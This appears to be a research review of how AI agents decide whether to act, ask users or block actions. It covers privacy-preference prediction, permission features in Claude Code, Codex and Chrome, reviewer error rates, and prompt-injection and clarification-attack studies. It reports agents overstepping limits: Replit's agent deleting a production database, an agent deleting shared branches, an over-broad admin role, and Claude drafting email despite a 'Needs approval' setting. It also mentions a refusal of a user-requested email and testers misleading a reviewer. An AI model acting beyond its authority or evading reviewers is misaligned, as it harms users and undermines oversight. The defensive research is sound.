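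The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of the answers when given the person's experience with AI and general attitude to privacy, and 36.3% when given no information about them. These scores are not comparable with Wu and colleagues' 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers and a close answer counted as wrong. The models also had no record of the person's earlier decisions. Larger models and more reasoning barely helped, which suggests that the models were limited by a lack of information about the person.

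The models were least accurate for people with a lot of AI experience. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models predict such people will share freely, when they may be more careful. These people are probably the most likely to use agents, so average accuracy could overstate how well a model would serve an agent's early users.

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing models to apply general privacy norms also failed to capture what individual users wanted.

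In Yan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 and one group of participants judged the same 18 actions, so people and the model can be compared on actions as well as data. The model could allow an action or refer it to the user, but could not refuse it.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | People judging every action |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 7 of 7 referred to the user | 59.6% refused |
| Requested actions stopped | 3 of 11 referred to the user | 5.9% refused |

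When decisions were judged against the task, the model caught more unrequested actions than people did but also interfered more with requested ones. If one action in a hundred were unwanted, blocking every action the model referred would be worth about $3.65 more per action than having no check, using the dollar values from the rule for when to ask. Asking users about every action would be worth about $2.20 more than no check. If one action in a thousand were unwanted, both would be worse than no check, and blocking would be worse than asking.

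The experiment included only seven unrequested actions, all written for it and none hidden by an attacker, which is too few to establish that Claude Sonnet 5 is the better judge. Yan also found the two designs about equally good by a second measure. Before the session, participants said which kinds of action they wanted the agent to take automatically, ask about or never take. The outcomes matched these preferences 75.2% of the time when people judged every action and 74.1% when the model made the first selection.

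### Preferences, facts and permission

Whether Facebook may see a user's contacts is mostly a matter of preference, so the right measure is the user's own choice, and a model can do no better than predict it. Wu and colleagues' results show why judging permissions by what the task needs can be misleading. Participants withheld their social security numbers 46% of the time when a task required them. Wu and colleagues class this as "under-permissioning" but recognise that such refusals can be deliberate, and someone may well prefer to do without the service.

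The user's approval does not change whether an account belongs to the plumber. Suppose the user approves the payment to the thief and a model would have blocked it. A comparison that scores models against the user's choice would count this as a false block, and would count a model that pays the thief as correct. For payments, this would reward models for repeating their users' mistakes.

Permission is harder to score because an instruction can have more than one meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, the human judge and the model gave different answers about what "dates" covered. Only the user could say what he meant, and he might not have thought about it.

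Models disagree with one another, so they could not supply a neutral standard. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 13 models rate how private 250 texts were in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.54 with a simple prompt and 0.58 with a more detailed one.

A fairer comparison would score each part of a decision separately. For the plumber's invoice, researchers could check the account number against the plumber's real one, then tell the user the result and ask whether he wants to pay. The feedback stage of the ETH Zurich study comes closest to measuring this kind of informed choice. It would come closer if participants read neutral facts about each request instead of the model's argument for its own decision.

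## Products in use and reported incidents

Companies that sell agents have to decide how to check each action without waiting for better experiments. In April 2026 most relied on settings and approval windows, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also built models that check actions in the user's place. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their models, and Anthropic has compared its model's decisions with people's on the same commands.

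### What 21 products offered in April 2026

For their position paper, Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. They read public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, and sorted the agents' security mechanisms into five kinds.

| Mechanism | What the user does | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Sets which folders, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 |
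| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses an action while the agent works | 15 |
| Policies | Writes rules for the agent | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Only states the task, and the system checks actions against it | 0 |

The count for policies seems too high. The detailed list behind it has 14 entries but only 11 products, because Claude Code appears three times and Cursor twice.

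The counts are also a poor guide to how well the mechanisms work. Several of the policies are text files that the agent reads and may or may not obey. Some approval windows display "Allow this action?" without any context. Many products have an "always allow" button that expands the agent's permissions with each click, but the survey found only two products with any way to reduce them again.

Wang and colleagues call the pattern a natural experiment. They argue that 21 teams, working separately, chose human participation because they had found it more reliable. However, the survey does not compare the errors that users make with those that automated checks make, and other explanations also fit the counts. Phones and browsers have asked for permission for years, so designers may have copied a familiar form. If a user clicks "allow", the company can argue that the user accepted the risk. An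 approval window is also easy to build, while an automated check needs testing, adds delay and annoys users when it blocks something they wanted. Companies also watch their competitors, so the 21 teams' decisions may not have been independent.

The survey's definitions also favour its conclusion. Wang and colleagues counted mechanisms in which a person takes part and left out purely automated defences, so their count can't show that companies prefer human participation to those defences. They included intent anchoring because they considered the user's request a kind of participation.

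### Five agents tried by hand

Michael and Roesner examined fewer products but tested them directly. In late May and early June 2026, they set up five agents with new accounts: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works on files on the user's computer), Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat mode and its agent mode. Where an agent had permission settings, they gave it access to a test mailbox or a folder, set it a task, and repeated the task under each setting. They then revoked the access and checked whether the agent still had it.

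Four of the five agents asked for permission at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. The fifth agent, ChatGPT's agent mode, works in a browser on a remote computer. It had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed approval to do so.

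Claude and Codex also appeared to use models to review actions. Codex had a visible setting for this, which was off by default and applied to every tool in a session. The Claude chatbot had no such setting, and a model sometimes seemed to approve actions without telling the user, even under a setting called "Needs approval". ChatGPT seemed to have an automatic check that made it stricter. It refused to send an email that looked like a prompt injection, although the user had asked it to.

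Once Claude Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers could not revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had the permission when they reopened it.

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend to offer either frequent questions or an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or control. They could observe the products only from outside, so they can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often it occurs or exactly what causes it.

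### Models that judge in the user's place

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. It began as a research preview for Team plan customers. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on that plan and on individual subscriptions, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

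According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check, and can edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the judging model. A fast first pass gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. A slower second pass rechecks the actions the first one flagged.

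The model checks each action against more than 20 rules about dangerous behaviour, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user has authorised. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

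Auto mode also overrides some permissions that users have given. For example, if a user has allowed every Python command, auto mode ignores that rule, because Python can run almost anything and the rule would bypass the check. The model should also never approve sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature that OpenAI released for Codex in late April 2026. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent tries to act outside it, a second agent reviews the action based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. The second agent may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

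Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have been asked to approve all 720 actions. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer does not handle requests for permission to operate other apps on the user's computer, so those still go to a person.

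Google's design for Chrome comes closest to a pure check of intent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) presented it in December 2025 as part of upcoming agent features. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and rejects it if it doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot send it instructions directly.

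Chrome also limits which origins (roughly, websites) the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version tracked only the second list. The user still has to confirm before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, or signs in with a stored password. The agent should also pause before making a payment or sending a message.

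In the case of the plumber's invoice, only the confirmation could stop a payment to the thief, because the task involves both the mail site and the bank, and a payment fits the request.

### Whether the count of zero still holds

The survey defines intent anchoring as using the user's ordinary request as the standard for checking the agent's actions, without requiring a separate security decision from the user. Chrome's critic fits this definition closely, so the count of zero products no longer holds. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex fit it in part, since they consult the user's request but also apply general rules about danger.

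Wang and colleagues' count of zero was already doubtful in April 2026, because their survey includes Claude Code, whose auto mode had come out the month before. They cite Claude Code documentation from 2025, which may explain the omission. The count also depended partly on how they drew the categories, since they list a judging model in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, under policies.

Their claim that no product relies on a model alone has held up better. All three products combine the model with fixed limits and can return some decisions to the user. But when auto mode allows an action, the user never sees a request for approval, so the model makes the final decision.

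Companies have commercial reasons to use both approval windows and automatic reviewers, so the adoption of either does not show that people or models are reliable reviewers. An agent that stops less often gets more done, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

The published tests are better evidence than adoption, although almost all of them come from the companies that sell the products.

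| Reviewer | Test | Unwanted actions missed | Wanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% | |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% | |
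| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| Chrome's critic | None published | | |

The 17% is the most informative figure for judging intent, because the actions came from real work. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed.

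In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the model would take this as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. A better list of dangerous commands would not fix these errors, because the model had already recognised the danger.

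The first pass alone missed 6.6% of overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second pass cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were unwanted, the full system would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 that the user wanted. At the dollar values used earlier, losses would fall from $5,000 to about $1,050.

In its case for auto mode, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, and cites this as evidence that the model is useful. But false blocks alone could explain that figure. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

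OpenAI's rates for missed violations all come from artificial cases. The low figure for prompt injections covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8%, though they consider many of those cases too minor to block. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

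Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested both products for Anthropic with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judging model works, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The Codex result is more useful, because 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without Auto-review. With Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded, a reduction of about two-thirds. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

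### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the permission window displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers didn't know which part of their behaviour the study measured.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. If the testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode let through, they would have caught only six of its 116 misses.

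This is far below the 59.6% of unrequested actions that people refused in Yan's experiment, where unwanted requests were common. Anthropic's testers saw one among routine requests while they worked, which is probably closer to everyday use. In the earlier worked example, asking the user was worthwhile only if they caught at least 12% of unwanted actions, and the testers barely reached that.

The study also contains the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

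The result is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about intent, because people can recognise a clearly dangerous command without knowing what the user wants. Testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the model refused wanted commands in this study. It also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced auto mode as the default.

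Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their projects or habits could explain part of the gap. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

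Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which live services depend on. Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests could come from either careful or careless users. With *p*, *h* and *f* as in the rule for when to ask, the approval rate is

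(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *h*).

Suppose that 1% of requests are unwanted. An approval rate of 97% could mean that users refuse every unwanted request and just over 2% of wanted ones, or that they refuse only about 3% of each. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how well users catch unwanted requests. Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, which is compatible with catching most of the bad cases in OpenAI's tests.

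According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with the goal, while a permission request often shows only a command. However, users may also reject a plan because they want to improve it, so the two rates don't measure attention to the same kind of risk.

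Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These settings count as authorisation, but they don't show that the user would have approved each action that followed.

In a study of Claude Code published in February 2026, Anthropic found that automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so in over 40%, according to the summary that CFA UK reposted.

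Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with an increase from 5% to about 9% according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. But users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that runs without approvals, so the increase doesn't show that supervision was equally good.

Automatic approval may have grown because the agent earned users' trust, because users tired of requests, or because some had wanted fewer requests from the start and learned only later how to turn them off. The last explanation is possible because Claude Code required approval for each action by default, according to the study's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

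### Four incidents

Reported incidents can show how a safeguard fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails, because nobody publishes records of the times an approval or a rule worked. It is also easy, after an accident, to think of a rule that would have prevented it. The following cases are therefore useful mainly for identifying which decision went wrong.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sandbox settings that let the agent change production data during a development task. They don't report whether anyone was asked to approve the deletion. They attribute the agent's broad access to the product's open default in one place and to permissions that had built up over time in another. This affects who made the mistake, because a user must have granted the accumulated permissions but may never have looked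 at a default.

A rule denying the agent write access to production data would have stopped the deletion under either explanation, without any judgement about intent. Human approval would have helped only if the product had asked for it and the user had understood the command. An automated check might well have caught the deletion, because destroying live data is rarely part of a development task, but the published miss rates make this uncertain.

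The second case comes from Anthropic's internal log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent asked first.

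A fixed rule against deleting branches on the server would have prevented this, but it would also block deletions that users want. Anthropic says auto mode would now stop the command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. That is not certain, because auto mode's typical mistake is to treat words like "clean up the PR" as consent to something drastic. Asking the user would have worked well if the question had made clear that the branches were on the shared server, since the user knew which branches they meant.

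In the third case, auto mode prevented the harm. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The judging model detected that the role went far beyond the request. A check that tested only whether the action helped with the task might have allowed it, because an administrator can also read billing data. A person who saw only the role's name would have needed to know what powers it carried to spot the problem. A policy against granting administrator roles would also have prevented the harm. Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode, so it shows that the model can catch such an error but not how reliably it does so.

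Michael and Roesner found the fourth case in the Claude chatbot in 2026. They set the permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and gave Claude an email task. Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the action as requiring no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log confirms that the approval step did not take place.

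A task-alignment check would not have helped, because a draft serves a request to write an email. Judging the action against the request may even have caused the problem, since the request suggested permission but the setting required Claude to ask. Simple code that read the setting and held the action until the user answered would have prevented it. The draft did no damage, and the user could delete it. Claude still overstepped by the standard that Zhang and colleagues take from the law of agency, because the user had explicitly kept that decision for themselves.

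## Tests of systems that decide when to ask the user

A system that uses both automated checks and a person has to decide which actions the person sees. If it shows too many, the person may stop reading them, and if it shows too few, its mistakes go uncaught. Researchers have tested several ways to make this choice, but none with real users. In some tests they assumed how the user would answer, and in others a language model played the user.

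### Asking only when the source of the data raises a doubt

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a tool call if it can show that the call is safe, and otherwise asks the user. Like AgentArmor, the system uses information-flow control. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. A policy sets which labels each tool accepts. For example, a payment tool might accept only trusted data.

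The difficulty is that an agent reads its whole history before each step. If one untrusted email made every later action untrusted, the system would ask about almost everything. RTBAS therefore works out which parts of the history the next step depends on, and combines only their labels. If *R* is the set of relevant parts and ℓ(*m*) the label of part *m*, the label of the step is

*L* = ⨆ ℓ(*m*), for all *m* in *R*.

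The symbol ⨆ means that the result is untrusted if any relevant part is untrusted, and private if any is private. RTBAS then hides everything with a stricter label than *L* from the agent. It runs a tool call *t* without asking if

*L* ⊑ *P*(*t*),

which means that *L* is no stricter than the policy *P* allows for that call.

RTBAS finds the relevant parts of the history in one of two ways. In one, a second language model reads the history, with each part marked and numbered, and lists the parts that the next step needs. In the other, the agent drafts its next step, and a small open model measures how strongly each part of the history influenced the draft. A neural network then uses these measurements to decide whether each part is relevant. Zhong and colleagues trained the network on 40 labelled cases from AgentDojo, and it reached 81% accuracy on test data.

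Both methods make mistakes, and an attacker's text might mislead the judging model, but a mistake does little damage to security. If the model wrongly leaves out an untrusted email, RTBAS hides it, so it can't influence the action. If the model includes too much, the user gets an unnecessary question. This is an advantage over Task Shield, where a misled judging model may let the attacker's action through.

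Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS prevented all targeted attacks on AgentDojo with only a 2% loss of utility. That figure covers only runs with an attack, in which the unprotected agent also tends to fail more of the user's tasks. In those runs, the loss was less than 1% with the judging model and 3% with the attention method. Without an attack, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively. On the Slack tasks, many of which require the agent to act on what it reads on untrusted websites, the agent completed only 22% with the judging model and 33% with the attention method.

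RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy, but in one office task it did not track the planted text, because the text was in material labelled as trusted.

This test had no user, so RTBAS skipped every call it would have asked about, as if the user had refused them all. The measured loss of utility is probably too high, because a user who approved the wanted calls would get more done. The perfect security record also depends on the assumption that the user refuses every call, since a user who approved everything would let the flagged attacks through.

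A separate test with 37 shopping, payment and flight tasks measured whether RTBAS asked at the right times before using private data. (The paper seems to swap its definitions of the two errors. The column headings here follow the results.)

| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary question | Tasks where it should have asked but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 29.7% | 0% |
| Never ask, and hide all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
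| RTBAS with a judging model | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS with the attention method | 16.2% | 10.8% |

When RTBAS fails to ask the user, the task may fail, but the private data stays hidden, so the errors in the last column are less serious than they look. The two RTBAS methods differ by only three tasks. If the user refused every request, the agent still completed 40% of the tasks with the judging model and 43% with the attention method, while an agent that always asked completed none.

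RTBAS roughly doubled the average time for a banking task, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 or 9.7 seconds. If the policy required trusted data for payments, RTBAS would ask the user before paying the plumber's invoice, regardless of who owned the account.

### Counting how often an agent needs approval

RTBAS's loss of utility comes from comparing an agent that is not allowed to ask for help with an unprotected agent that can do anything. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues consider such a comparison unfair in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Real products often require the user to approve consequential actions, so a better system benefits the user by asking less often. Kolluri and colleagues define autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions an agent can take without approval while remaining secure.

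Their two measures are not quite that fraction. Let *v*(τᵢ) be the number of calls in the agent's run on task *i* that the policy doesn't permit without approval. The approval load, which they call "HITL load" (for "human in the loop"), is the total for all completed tasks:

load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), for completed tasks *i*.

The other measure, TCR@*k*, is the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

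TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a ten-item to-do list that arrives by email. The user can approve the ten actions separately or "endorse" the email, which means declaring it trustworthy so that the agent can act on it without further questions.

| Task | Completed? | Requests with separate approvals | Requests with endorsement |
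|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise tomorrow's calendar | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Pay the plumber's invoice | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Do the ten items on the list | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Rebook a cancelled flight | No | 6 | 6 |

With separate approvals, the load is 11, TCR@0 is 25% and TCR@1 is 50%. With endorsement, the load falls to 2 and TCR@1 rises to 75%. The six requests for the flight don't count towards the load, because the agent failed to rebook it. Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks because they think a user would probably notice the lack of progress and stop. An agent can therefore reduce its load by failing at tasks that need approval, so the load is informative only alongside the completion rate.

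Kolluri and colleagues built the agent Prudentia to keep the number of approvals low. It hides untrusted text from the planning model. The model knows the policies and must justify any decision to read that text. To read it, the model can either ask the user to endorse the text, or read it without endorsement and ask the user about later actions. The results below are from AgentDojo with GPT-5, the newest of the four models they tested.

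| Agent | Tasks completed, with any number of approvals | Tasks completed without approval | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with data labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, while the agent that always asked needed about three for every four. The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia reduced the load from 59.4 to 23.8 but completed only 61.4% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for the agent that always asked. Prudentia's banking tasks with GPT-4o cost an average of 3.9 cents each, about ten times as much as with the agent that only had data labels. Kolluri and colleagues say they have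 not yet tried to reduce this cost.

On WASP, the test for web agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack diverted it from the user's task. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. However, WASP has only two kinds of user task, commenting on a post and upvoting one. The agent can do both without reading what strangers have written, so Prudentia could keep that text hidden. Paying an invoice is harder because the agent has to take the account number from it.

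Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without an attack, and assumed that a person would approve every call the task needed and stop every call that came from an injection. With real users, the number of requests might not change much, but the claim that no attack succeeds would no longer hold. If users missed harmful requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, or as the volunteers who saw the best approval window in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, between a quarter and seven-eighths of the attacks that reached an approval window would succeed. Showing users fewer requests might help, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

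Endorsement also makes each answer more important. Endorsing the to-do list saves nine interruptions, but one careless answer can let through ten unwanted actions. Endorsement could even remove the only useful question about the plumber's invoice. The system would ask whether the email is trustworthy, the user would see an ordinary invoice and say yes, and the agent could then pay without showing the user an approval window with the account number.

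Kolluri and colleagues concede that information-flow control can replace human approval only for security, and cannot detect when an agent has misunderstood the task. Emily's agent, for example, deleted emails when she had asked only for suggestions. No attacker was involved, so checking the source of the data might not have revealed anything wrong. Some of the questions that Prudentia avoids asking could have prevented such mistakes.

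### Confirming permissions before the work begins

An agent can also ask all its questions at the start. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for agents that use a web browser. The position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do, so the system checks the requests that the browser sends to the website instead of the agent's clicks and typing. Each website supplies a list that matches these requests to actions such as "place order". The website or another trusted party also supplies ready-made policies, such as one that allows purchases up to a chosen amount.

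A language model reads the user's request and the policy descriptions, selects the smallest set of policies the task needs, and fills in any amounts. The user then sees the selected policies in a dialog and can change them before confirming. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. As in Conseca, the model runs before the agent reads anything.

Meng and colleagues tested the selection on 209 tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The table gives the range across the three models.

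| Type of website | Tasks | Correct set of policies | Correct policies and amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 149 | 96.6% to 99.3% | 81.3% to 96.9% (32 tasks) |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4% to 100% | 100% (5 tasks) |
| Software projects | 24 | 95.8% to 100% | No tasks with amounts |

These results are good, but the requests were unusually clear. Meng and colleagues rewrote tasks from an existing benchmark so that each specified its website and realistic limits. CELLMATE rejects a request such as "purchase a coffee maker" because it doesn't specify a shop. Ordinary users would probably have to learn to write more exact requests.

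A user would have to notice these mistakes in the dialog. In one task, the user wanted to add a sofa under 300 dollars to a wish list, but a model selected permission to add items to the shopping cart. Models sometimes selected more permissions than the task needed, for instance when creating a software project could involve optional steps the user hadn't requested. In other cases they left out a needed permission, such as permission to rename a list that the user wanted to create and then rename.

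Users are likely to notice a missing permission because the agent gets stuck. An unnecessary permission does not interrupt the agent, so users have to spot it among several sensible ones. Because the selection is nearly always right, users may get used to confirming the dialog without reading it. Meng and colleagues report no test of the dialog with people. The accuracy figures therefore describe only the model, and it is unknown how many of its mistakes users would correct or how many they would add.

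A user also has to think about what a limit doesn't cover. A limit of 50 dollars per order still allows two orders of 49 dollars. CELLMATE can also limit the number of orders, but someone has to turn that limit on.

To test security, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for software projects. The scripts tried actions such as deleting a project or stealing access keys, while the policies allowed only what was needed to comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12. This is strong evidence that enforcement works when the attacker needs a forbidden action, but they acknowledge that CELLMATE cannot prevent the misuse of permitted actions. In the plumber's invoice example, the dialog would appear before the agent had opened the mail, so it could not show the account number.

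### Asking for missing information

An agent requests approval for an action it has already chosen, but it asks a clarifying question earlier, when it doesn't know enough to choose well. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such questions help coding agents. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer version of each of 500 reports of real software problems. The agents then tried to solve the problems with the full report, with the vague version alone, or with the vague version and the chance to ask questions. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report.

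Asking questions raised the success rate of the model that gained most by 74% relative to working from the vague version alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

The simulated user made questions look more useful than they would often be in practice. It nearly always had the answer because it could read the full text from which the researchers had removed the missing details. Real users may not remember such details, and may guess instead of saying they don't know. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a person reporting a problem might not. This probably made little difference for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which obtained the file locations in only 9% of cases.

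The researchers also had to require the models to ask questions in this experiment, because they rarely did so otherwise. In a separate test, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could tell vague reports from complete ones with good accuracy (89% and 84%). Newer models may do better, but an agent that doesn't notice a gap won't ask about it. The 74% is therefore closer to the most that questions could contribute than to what a user would gain by default.

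The experiment measured whether the agent solved the problem, not whether it stayed within its authority. It supports the view that users have information models lack, but it is not evidence that users are good at judging an agent's actions.

Questions can also create a security risk, because the answer is another text that an attacker might tamper with. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *ASPI*, using 728 scenarios based on AgentDojo. They tested each combination of user task and attacker's goal in two main ways. In one, the request was complete and the attacker's planted text came from an ordinary tool. In the other, the request lacked a detail, the agent asked for it, and the planted text came with the reply.

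| Model | Attack success with a complete request | Attack success through the reply to a question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Near zero | Near zero |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

The paper's subtitle attributes the increase to "seeking ambiguity clarification", but the results suggest a narrower explanation. When the planted text came from an ordinary tool in both conditions, having asked a question made much less difference. Attack success rose by only 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points for the Gemini models, hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and fell for DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Qwen models. Most of the increase in the table therefore comes from the reply itself, as agents were much more likely to follow planted text in an answer they had requested.

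The risk in practice depends on who can write to the channel that carries the user's answer. If the user types the answer into the agent's own window, an attacker can't change it, although the user might paste in something an attacker wrote. If the answer passes through a shared document or another program, an attacker may be able to add to it. Sehwag and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already done this, so their results don't show how often it would happen.

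GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It supplied only the missing detail and was not asked to check what the agent did next. A real user who also had to approve actions might have stopped some of the attacks. However, the agents often completed the user's task along with the attacker's, so a user who looked only at the result might not notice the attack.

Sehwag and colleagues reduced attack success on Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0% by filtering for suspicious passages, and to 23.9% by restricting the available tools. A simpler precaution might be to accept only the kind of answer the agent asked for. For example, a field that accepts only a date cannot contain instructions.

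### Limiting what models decide and asking people about the rest

In the position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) propose a general division of work between rules, models and people. They give arguments and examples but no experiment. They observe that an agent often has to change its plan, for instance when a web service has moved or a failed test reveals a new problem. Its permissions may then have to change too, and something has to decide whether that change is legitimate.

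Xiang and colleagues propose using fixed rules wherever these are sufficient. Rules cannot easily determine whether a new source of data serves the user's task, so a model would decide such questions. The model would receive only a structured record of the task and the proposed change, not the web page or email that prompted the change. People would decide cases that remain ambiguous.

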